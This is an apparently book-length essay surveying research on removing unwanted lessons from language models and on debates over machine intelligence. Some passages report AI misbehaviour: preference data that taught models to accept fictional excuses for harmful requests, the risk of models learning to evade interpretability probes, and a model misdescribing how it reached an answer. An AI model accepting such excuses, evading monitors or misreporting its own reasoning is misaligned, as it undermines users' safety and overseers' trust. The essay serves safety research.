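To use this method, a developer has to know which unwanted lessons the data contains. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find them before training. They studied preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training on this data makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Their main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such examples.

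The researchers ran the responses through a model with a sparse autoencoder and recorded which groups of features were more common in the preferred responses. They predicted that the same features would become more common in the model's own answers after training. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions about particular contexts, such as how answers to a certain kind of physics question would change, accounted for 58%.

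The 90% is less impressive than it looks because this training is meant to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones. The team also measured the changes with the same autoencoder, on prompts from the same dataset. The predictions about particular contexts are more useful because they can reveal lessons nobody would think to test for. One small group of examples rewarded stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the nearby fish. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also began to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although a general test of flattery had shown almost no change.

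More seriously, Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, partly because in some examples the preferred response accepted a fictional excuse for such a request and the rejected response refused. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that published Dolci, points out that Goodfire could trace this only because the individual responses and intermediate versions of the model were public. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding way to get such warnings. They average the internal activity a dataset produces, add that average to a model that hasn't trained on the data yet, and see which biases appear.

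### Four ways to remove a lesson

Bhalla and colleagues derive their remedies from a standard formula for this kind of training. If a model originally gives a response the probability π₀, the ideal result of training gives it a probability proportional to

π₀ × *e*^(*r*/*β*),

where *r* is the reward for the response and *β* controls how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward is 1 point higher for the one with emojis. If *β* is 0.5, that answer becomes *e*² or about 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the model chooses it 88% of the time. Subtracting the extra point returns the figure to 50%.

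| Method | What the developer changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples or words that carry the unwanted lesson |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the unwanted feature from the reward |
| Activation steering | Adds the unwanted feature to the network's activity, as in the example with *a* and *b* |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, so that the model need not learn it as a general habit |

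The researchers tested these methods by planting five traits in the training data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to bring up goblins. They altered the data for 5% of prompts, but the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tasks. All four methods reduced the planted traits. Filtering individual words worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words.

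The problems already present in Dolci were harder to fix. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the methods could prevent the loss of safeguards while keeping a similar gain in general performance. But they only partly reduced the flattery about physics, and only partly stopped the model from inventing web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects.

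Looking inside the model helped find the problems, since a developer is unlikely to write a test for stories about dead fish. It was less essential for fixing them, because inoculation prompting requires only a sentence that describes the trait, and it worked on the planted traits too.

### Rewarding a model with a probe

Invented links are one kind of hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to train away because someone has to check each claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the model's internal activity to make checking easier. A probe can often detect from this activity when a claim is likely to be false, even when the model's wording is confident.

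The team worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

1. Gemma answered long factual questions, and a stronger model with web search marked which claims were false.
2. The researchers used these marks to train two probes, one to find claims in a text and the other to estimate the chance that each is false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, the software asked Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
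4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read the response, and further probes on the copy's activity estimated whether the withdrawal or correction was good. This estimate, combined with checks that the response was readable and on topic, became the reward.

The frozen copy makes cheating harder. If the probes read the activity of the model in training, the model could earn rewards by changing that activity while still making false claims. With a frozen copy, it can affect the probes only through the text it writes, so that text has to produce activity in the original Gemma that the probes score as a good correction.

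The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. Another 13 came from its corrections, and 35 came from those corrections reducing false claims in the rest of the answer. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted in the text, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so developers would lose much of the benefit if they stopped running the probes while the model answered.

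The training was still worthwhile. The probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while having the stronger model check every response would have cost an estimated $344,000. When the researchers generated 256 possible responses to each false claim, choosing one with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing one based on Gemma's own written ratings.

The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. It lost two points on MMLU and changed by at most one point on the other nine benchmarks. The same stronger model provided the marks used to train the probes and judged the final results, which is a weakness, although the researchers checked many of its judgements by hand.

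The probes detect a property of Gemma's activity, but they don't explain how the model recalls a fact or why it gets one wrong. Detecting that property was still enough to change a tendency that has no separate part a developer could delete.

### Training on the test

Some AI safety researchers object to any use of these tools in training. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed keeping interpretability as an independent test of whether a finished model is safe. A model trained against a probe might pass the probe's test without having improved, as a student who has seen the exam can pass without knowing the subject.

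McGrath accepts that this is a real problem and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. Developers test a finished model much less often, so they can use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate another model for a long time. McGrath admits that this is hypothetical and that the tools may not be different enough. The most successful ones share an assumption about how networks represent information, so they might all miss something that a model learned to represent in another way.

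Separate tools also won't stay independent if developers keep adjusting the training until the test finds nothing wrong, because the developers are then training against the test too, only more slowly.

In the hallucination study, the reward probes still worked when the researchers ran them on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, so the model had apparently not learned to hide false claims from them. But the study tested only one behaviour in one fairly small model, after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say a model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

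### Separating memory from reasoning

Researchers can also edit a network after training. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that language models use to recite memorised text. They measured how sensitive the model's error is to changes in its weights, without tracing any particular passage.

Shifting a trained network's weights a small distance *δ* in some direction raises the error by about ½*cδ*², where *c* is the curvature in that direction. Suppose almost every text uses one direction, with a curvature of 1, and only one memorised passage uses another, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over 1,000 texts, the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Shifting the weights in the second direction would ruin the network's recall of the memorised passage but hardly affect the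 average error. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good places to look for memorised text.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for a model with 7 billion weights and removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers. The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. The share of famous quotations it recited fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, although the researchers had not used these quotations to design the edit. After a competing method, which learned from examples of what to forget, the model still recited 60% of the quotations.

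The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, even though most people would class arithmetic as reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

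One explanation is that the model had memorised many sums, and another is that it calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't say which is right, because low curvature shows only that a direction matters to few texts. Rare facts were also more fragile than common ones. The model still named a country's largest city about as well as before, but its score on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

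The edit does separate abilities, and the researchers didn't need a list of everything to remove, although they used memorised examples to choose the layers. But the network's structure determined where the abilities divided. A designer who wanted a machine that reasons well and knows few facts would also lose much of the machine's arithmetic ability, and might have to give it a calculator. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

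### Finding a fact and removing it

A designer who wants to remove a particular fact would look for where the model stores it. A common method for finding it is causal tracing. For example, researchers scramble the words "Eiffel Tower" in a question about where it stands, so the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activity in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, they conclude the layer is important for the fact.

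In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results show where to edit a fact. They edited facts at various layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results. After they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. Even if a fact's information passes through one layer, an edit at another layer can still change the answer.

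Guo and colleagues suggest a reason in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). To answer a question about an athlete's sport, a model first looks up the sport and later extracts it. Tracing from the output can point to the extraction stage. Editing that stage leaves the sport in the model's activity, so the model might still extract it by a different route when asked another question. Guo and colleagues therefore hypothesise that edits at the lookup stage are more durable.

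Such disputes are hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the facts themselves. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset of personal details, such as email addresses and birth cities, and divided the people into six groups. In most of the network, training on a group's details could change only the 5% of weights randomly assigned to that group. The researchers then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove three of the groups.

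The researchers scored each method on how well it picked out the right weights to change, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method, for which the researchers specified the weights to change, scored 0.915. The existing method still stopped the model from giving the email addresses almost as well as the simple one, so testing only the model's answers would not have revealed how much less accurately it picked out the weights.

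When the researchers trained the models a little more, on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back if they had been removed by the method that used their known location. For phone and driving licence numbers, the best existing method worked equally well. Knowing where a fact is stored can evidently help, but the researchers had made this unusually easy by confining each fact to known weights. An ordinary model may spread the same fact much more widely.

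### Why unlearned abilities return

Further training often brings back what unlearning seemed to remove. Rathi and Radford saw this with medicine, and Roland and colleagues saw it with virology. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, partly blame how researchers measure success. Most tests check whether a model still answers certain questions correctly, so a method can pass by suppressing the answer while leaving the knowledge intact.

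Preventing a model from using a piece of knowledge in its answers usually takes a smaller change than erasing the knowledge. A little further training can then undo the change, whereas a model that never had the knowledge would have to learn all of it. Researchers therefore compare how quickly an unlearned model and one that never saw the material learn it. If the unlearned model is much faster, it had kept some of what it learned.

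### Six models with different entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the unwanted knowledge shares structure with a model's other knowledge, but until recently the evidence was indirect. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) estimated how connected each fact was from links between characters and events in the Harry Potter books, and between US senators on Wikipedia. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between connectedness and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to give generic answers, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33.

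Another method, which directly raised the models' error on the facts, reversed the relationship to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the well-connected facts became the hardest to recall. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so raising the error on one also damages the rest. If so, entanglement can make a fact harder to remove with one method and easier with another. But connections between names in a text are only a rough guide to shared structure in a network.

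In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt directly varied how entangled biology was with other subjects. Their six models had 254 million weights each and were all trained on the same Wikipedia articles. They used Selective Gradient Masking to separate biology from other subjects for a different share of the training steps in each model: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. More masking separated biology further on three measures of the models' internal activity, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

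The researchers then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, leaving the part reserved for biology in place and giving the methods no information about it. To compare the models fairly, they measured the damage to other subjects when each model's error on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of that size means the model assigns the correct next word in a biology article about two-thirds of the probability it did before (*e*^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was 1.3 times smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

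This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful. Wybitul and colleagues note that masking may also have changed other properties of the models, so they can't attribute the whole effect to entanglement. The result also has limited practical use, because a developer who can label the biology articles before training could use Selective Gradient Masking as intended and delete the reserved part.

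### Abilities without a forget set

A developer could leave biology articles out of the training data, but it may be unclear what it would mean to remove a more general ability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often call by the same name. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, so the result should match a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, so the result should match a model that never saw any example of it.

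Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pages of arithmetic and a developer wants to remove the influence of ten of them. A model trained on the other 990 would probably add just as well, so successful untraining would change almost nothing. To make the model unlearn arithmetic, the developer would have to make it match one trained without any of the 1,000 pages. The ten pages could serve as examples, but the method would have to generalise from them to the rest.

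This definition works only if there is a full set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues say that some general abilities, such as edge detection (finding the boundaries of objects in an image), may have no such set. A network can learn edge detection from almost any photograph. A network trained without photographs might not detect edges, but it also couldn't recognise anything else, so it couldn't serve as the standard for a network that lacks only edge detection. Planning raises the same difficulty in language models.

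The designer would have to define such an ability another way, either by the tasks the model should fail or by the part it should lack. Bair and colleagues defined arithmetic by tasks when they removed it by switching off five attention heads, so they didn't need to know which training texts had taught it. But a list of tasks can't cover everything a general ability does, and a model that fails all of them may still plan in situations nobody tested. Defining the ability by its parts would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to show which parts do the planning and what they compute.

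## Judging whether the result is intelligent

Suppose a designer builds a machine that is excellent at mathematics, knows no virology and has no wish to influence anyone. Critics could still deny that it is intelligent. They might say that a machine people fully understand is only a mechanism, that this machine reaches its answers by the wrong kind of process, or that it lacks something every intelligent being needs, such as drives, a body or a social sense.

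*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the practical consequences of this question with a hypothetical doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but it may have used shortcuts that fail on an unusual case. The doctor needs to know whether it has grasped how the disease's causes and symptoms are connected or is only repeating medical language. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to draw this distinction without the word "understanding" ends up reinventing the concept under another name.

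### Explaining a machine away

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing observed that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own "state of mind and training" as on its properties. People who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so two people may disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules. Turing also described an experiment in which a weak chess player plays against either another weak player or a person mechanically following written rules. He had tried a version of it and reported that the player may find it hard to tell which opponent they are facing.

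Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, set out to change readers' minds about a program in this way. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained a program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist.

1. ELIZA scans the user's message for keywords, such as "you", and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries templates that go with that keyword. One template looks for "you" followed later by "me", and splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
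3. It puts the third piece into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user said earlier.

Weizenbaum expected readers to think "I could have written that" once they learned how ELIZA worked, and to see it as a curio rather than an intelligent program. However, IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users who confided in ELIZA still felt a sense of intimacy with it after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. People can feel close to something without thinking it intelligent, but an explanation evidently doesn't remove every impression of a mind.

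### The AI effect

AI researchers have long complained that people keep moving the boundary of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 2004 that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they call it just computation. Both explanations apply to a chess program, which succeeds in a way people understand, but only McCorduck's applies to the many things language models do successfully that nobody can fully explain.

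Psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who worked together at Stanford, looked for a related effect in experiments with nearly 5,000 people, which they describe in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They first sorted human traits into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people think it lacks, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the main test, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human.

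Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that AI seems to lack, but they did not give lower ratings to logic or language. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, though it is milder than the habit McCorduck described, in which people demote whatever machines have mastered. The participants also rated what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent, and they took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

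Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* that people regarded mental attributes as less unique to humans after exposure to language models. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is.

Neither team tested Turing's claim. Their participants learned what AI can do, whereas Turing was writing about people who learn how a machine does it. A direct test would show two groups the same performance and explain the mechanism to only one.

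### When an explanation should change someone's mind

A mind can be intelligent even if we can explain how it works. Young and O'Shea traced many of children's subtraction errors to particular rules, and nobody concluded that the children weren't thinking. A complete account of the brain would add many more rules, or something like them, but it wouldn't make anyone worse at solving problems.

Weizenbaum's readers were right to think less of ELIZA because of what the explanation revealed. One of Weizenbaum's examples turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule would ask someone who typed "I am a bus timetable" how long they had been a bus timetable. Anyone who knows the rule can predict failures that a short, friendly conversation would hide. With an equally complete explanation of the column-addition program, they could predict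 correct answers to sums that nobody has tried. So an explanation is a reason to think less of a machine if it reveals failures like ELIZA's, and otherwise may be a reason to think more of it.

The objection also has a more philosophical defence. *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'* reads Turing as suggesting that intelligence is "response-dependent", as some philosophers think colour and beauty are. On this view, a thing is red only if it looks red, so a machine that no longer seems intelligent to people might no longer be intelligent.

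But a tomato doesn't stop being red when someone looks at it through blue glasses. Philosophers who hold this view of colour usually specify a normal observer in normal light, and a similar theory of intelligence would have to specify whose response counts. If the observer knows the mechanism, people would also stop being intelligent once someone understood brains well enough. If the observer doesn't know it, the designer's knowledge has no bearing on whether the machine is intelligent.

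### Searle's room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave a different reason to doubt that machines think, one that doesn't depend on whether anyone understands them. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols, which is all a computer program does, can't by itself produce understanding.

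The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Similarly, no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, and no single rule in the column-addition program can add.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese, with very little contact between them. Searle found this absurd. But memorising rules for every possible conversation is also odd, and intuitions about someone who could do it may not be reliable.

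Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that the rulebook must contain general knowledge, which the book's author put there and which now works without the author. A Chinese speaker can answer a multiplication question about any two numbers. A finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many such questions, so it must contain a procedure for multiplying.

This is a good argument about the book, but Searle never denied that the book would produce the right answers. Choi infers meaning from right answers by defining meaning, in any field where answers can be right or wrong, as an arrangement of procedures that gives right answers. Searle would reject this definition because he held that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. In 1980 he applied this even to a program that imitates every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. He accepted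 that a machine could understand if it duplicated those causal powers, and not just the pattern of signals between nerve cells.

Searle's argument, if it is correct, applies to every program, including those that nobody understands. So it gives no reason to think that a machine with chosen capabilities is less intelligent than an ordinary language model.

### The size of Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine whose process is more obviously unintelligent. The machine, which philosophers often call Blockhead, stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Its programmers work out all the replies in advance, and it only looks them up. It would pass any test of conversation within that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers.

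Choi calculates how big the table would be for conversations of 100 words.

1. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and each needs an entry.
2. It takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to specify one word, so a reply of 100 words takes about 1,300 bits.
3. The whole table takes about 10⁴⁰⁰ × 1,300 bits, or roughly 10⁴⁰³.

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one bit, storing the table would take 10³²³ universes. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, one universe could hold only a table for conversations of 20 words, since 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰. Leaving out nonsense would still leave the table too big, because even if only ten words made sense at each point, conversations of 100 words would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

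The calculation doesn't refute Block's point, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, not what anyone could build. If a lookup table could in principle produce good conversation, then good conversation isn't by definition intelligence. But we can be sure that a real machine that converses well at length isn't Blockhead, so its good behaviour is still evidence of a process that generalises.

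Choi turns the contrast into a measure called intelligence density, log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* is the length of its complete description in bits. A table of single-digit multiplication has 100 entries of about 7 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Blockhead's is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A multiplication program stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit. The measure works well for distinguishing memorising from generalising, but it is a poor guide to the intelligence of a whole system, because a ten-line multiplication program also scores extremely high.

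### Looking for a table inside a network

A language model is not a complete table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects evidence from inside networks that the shallow combination of memorised fragments is also at best an incomplete account of how these models work.

One of the main examples is a small language model that learned the board game Othello. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or any picture of the board. In Othello, a single move can flip many pieces to the other colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers left all games that began with one opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the model still chose legal moves in them.

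They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Simple probes failed when trained to label pieces as black or white, but a later team got nearly perfect results by labeling them "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, just as being able to locate the jet streams in a climate model doesn't mean the model has a variable for them. So both teams changed the model's internal board, for example by flipping a piece. The model then chose moves that were legal only on the changed board, which a table of past games couldn't do because it has no internal board to change.

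Beckmann and Queloz's other main example is a small network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because the sum is 126 and the count starts again after 113. There are only 113² = 12,769 such sums, so a table of them would have been easy to store. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on the other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to almost 100%. The researchers analysed the network's internals and found the following procedure.

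1. It represents each number as an angle. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn.
2. It adds the angles, using formulas such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. A total of more than one turn wraps around automatically.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score based on cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* is the speed at which the circle turns. It combines the scores from five speeds.

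For the right answer, 13, the bracket (*a* + *b* − *c*) is 113, so the cosine is 1 at every speed. For the wrong answer 14, the cosine is still 0.998 when *k* = 1, but it falls to −0.94 when *k* = 50. But a fast circle also gives high scores to some answers far from 13, and the slower circles rule those out.

The researchers confirmed this by testing the network with the procedure switched off, then with everything else switched off. They also found that the network changed from memorising to calculating only if training penalised large weights. The same architecture can evidently learn either a table or a procedure, and high scores on the training examples don't show which it has learned.

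Both networks are tiny, and each learned only one thing. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. If it had simply memorised a list of facts about months, there would be no reason for those facts to share neurons with ordinary sums.

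### A jury with no foreman

The same models also take shortcuts. The Othello model seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1, instead of these two pathways.

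Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes on the table and adds some good and some bad ones. The last panel announces a single verdict, although no juror understood the whole case. In experiments on GPT-2, researchers searched 20 times for a small set of connections that could do a given task on its own, and found several sets with little overlap.

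We can usually assume that a person who can explain something can also use it, but a language model's explanation and its calculation may come from different mechanisms. So Queloz and Beckmann recommend asking whether a model understands a particular kind of task. They count it as understanding the task if it has mechanisms that reflect how the subject really works and reliably control its answers.

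Researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its activity included a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that fits all these symptoms. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model instead suggested checking for a loss of appetite, which fits a disease of the bile system, the other diagnosis represented in its activity. This was a single case, but it is the kind of evidence the doctor with the puzzling patient needs.

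This is strong evidence against the idea that language models only look things up. It also suggests that selective design has an advantage, because designers who know which part should produce an answer can check whether it did. None of this answers Searle, who would call rotating angles one more way of handling symbols.

### Whether the process has to be human

Some critics want more than a process that generalises. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a machine must share some of the structure of human thought, as well as its results, before we use theories of human thinking to explain it. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level performance.

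Their main target is Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices very well, and its makers offered it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that it does well because its training rewarded agreement with people. They described one standard experiment on learning from rewards to other language models that they had not trained on it, and some of these models fitted people's choices about as well. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, add that Centaur often still matches people's choices when the instructions are missing or misleading. People's choices depend on what the instructions mean, so Centaur probably arrives at the same choices in a different way.

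These are strong reasons not to treat Centaur as an explanation of the human mind, but they don't show that it lacks intelligence. Da Pelo and colleagues mention that an aeroplane flies by a different mechanism from a bird. An aeroplane is therefore a poor explanation of how birds fly, even though it flies itself. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which uses processes similar to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours. A machine can have either without the other.

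The demand for human structure also needs a limit. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, so nobody can require a complete match. Someone has to choose how much detail the machine must match, and critics and builders will disagree about that choice.

Richardson and colleagues call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs, and reserve "hard equivalence" for systems that also use the same steps and basic operations. They propose a standard between the two, based on whether a system goes through a similar activity of attempting, failing and revising. They list seven features, including returning to a problem over time, tolerating uncertainty and deciding which problems are worth solving. A swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site has some of these features, because scouts advertise rival sites and the swarm commits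 only as evidence builds up. This standard doesn't favour brains over other materials. But it is still a proposal about what "intelligence" should mean, and a machine that solved every problem at the first attempt would do badly on it.

### What the proofs of 2026 establish

In 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Proof checkers, programs that verify every logical step, have confirmed some of these proofs. The results show that these systems are competent, at least in mathematics. The systems can't have worked as Blockhead does, because its programmers would have had to know the proofs already, and nobody did. They can't have searched blindly either, because with ten possible moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try.

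The proofs do not show which of the remaining processes produced them. The same proof could come from a system that generates a huge number of plausible attempts and keeps whatever passes the checker, or from one that identifies why a method fails and changes its approach. Richardson and colleagues describe a finished proof as only "a preserved trace" of the work behind it, which leaves out the abandoned attempts. A proof checker examines only that trace.

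The system's own notes help only a little. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation behind its answer. A better test would be to change the notes or the internal state halfway through and see whether the rest of the proof changes accordingly, as the researchers did with the Othello board.

Richardson and colleagues also say that no current AI system frames the problem it is solving. That is true of these conjectures, which people had posed long before. But few people would call a mathematician's proof unintelligent because someone else posed the conjecture.

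### Machines with something left out

The remaining objection applies particularly to selective design, because the designer leaves things out on purpose. Subasioglu and Subasioglu think a truly intelligent machine would need, among other things, a body, or at least several senses that feed one shared picture of the world. They think it would also need "core directives", built-in aims that shape what it learns. They argue that two machines with the same experience but different aims would organise their knowledge differently. If so, a designer who removes a drive also changes how the machine thinks.

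Subasioglu and Subasioglu haven't built such a machine, and they leave open whether meeting all their conditions would be enough. Their conditions also describe human-like intelligence, so a machine without a body could fail to meet them and still reach human level. Hawkins and Byrnes both divide the brain into one part for knowledge and another for drives, but Hawkins thinks a machine can do without human drives, while Byrnes thinks it needs at least some, such as curiosity.

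A capability may be "essential" in two senses. Other capabilities may depend on it, as carrying depends on adding the columns, or people may refuse to call anything intelligent without it. Experiments can test whether a capability is essential only in the first sense.

Some omissions clearly don't matter in the first sense. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that nobody calls a competent adult unintelligent for not knowing a subject they have never come across. Similarly, Rathi and Radford's models without medical knowledge did no worse in physics, so they were ignorant of medicine rather than unintelligent. It is harder to call a machine merely ignorant if it lacks language, drives or any sense of what other people think.

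### People who lost language

Brain damage provides some evidence about how language relates to reasoning. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men had severe trouble with grammar, including sentences in which only the word order shows who did what to whom. Yet they could solve arithmetic problems with brackets and problems in which order matters, such as subtractions that give a negative answer if the numbers are swapped. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier described a man with similar damage who passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's false beliefs.

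These cases show that adults can reason well with very little grammar. The ablations by Han and colleagues suggest a similar division in language models. But all these men had used language normally for decades before their injuries, and they may have needed language to learn the skills they kept.

In the late 1970s, deaf students in Nicaragua began to develop a new sign language at school. Its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that these signers, by then adults, did worse on tests of false beliefs than younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing. Language may therefore be much more important for acquiring a theory of mind than for using one. A designer who wants a machine with social understanding but no language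 might do better to train it with language and then remove the language.

### People who lost a hemisphere, movement or initiative

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children have intellectual disabilities, partly because of the disease itself, but some grow up to hold jobs and converse normally. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested how well people who had lost one hemisphere in childhood could recognise words, which usually depends more on the left hemisphere, and faces, which usually depends more on the right. Participants averaged over 80% correct on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had lost, but did worse than people with both hemispheres.

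This is impressive evidence that intelligence doesn't require a complete human brain. It is weaker evidence that intelligence survives missing capabilities, because after the surgery the remaining half of the brain learned to do much of the other half's work, and the child grew up with most of the usual abilities. If a designer leaves out a part but lets the machine keep learning, the missing ability may come back in the same way.

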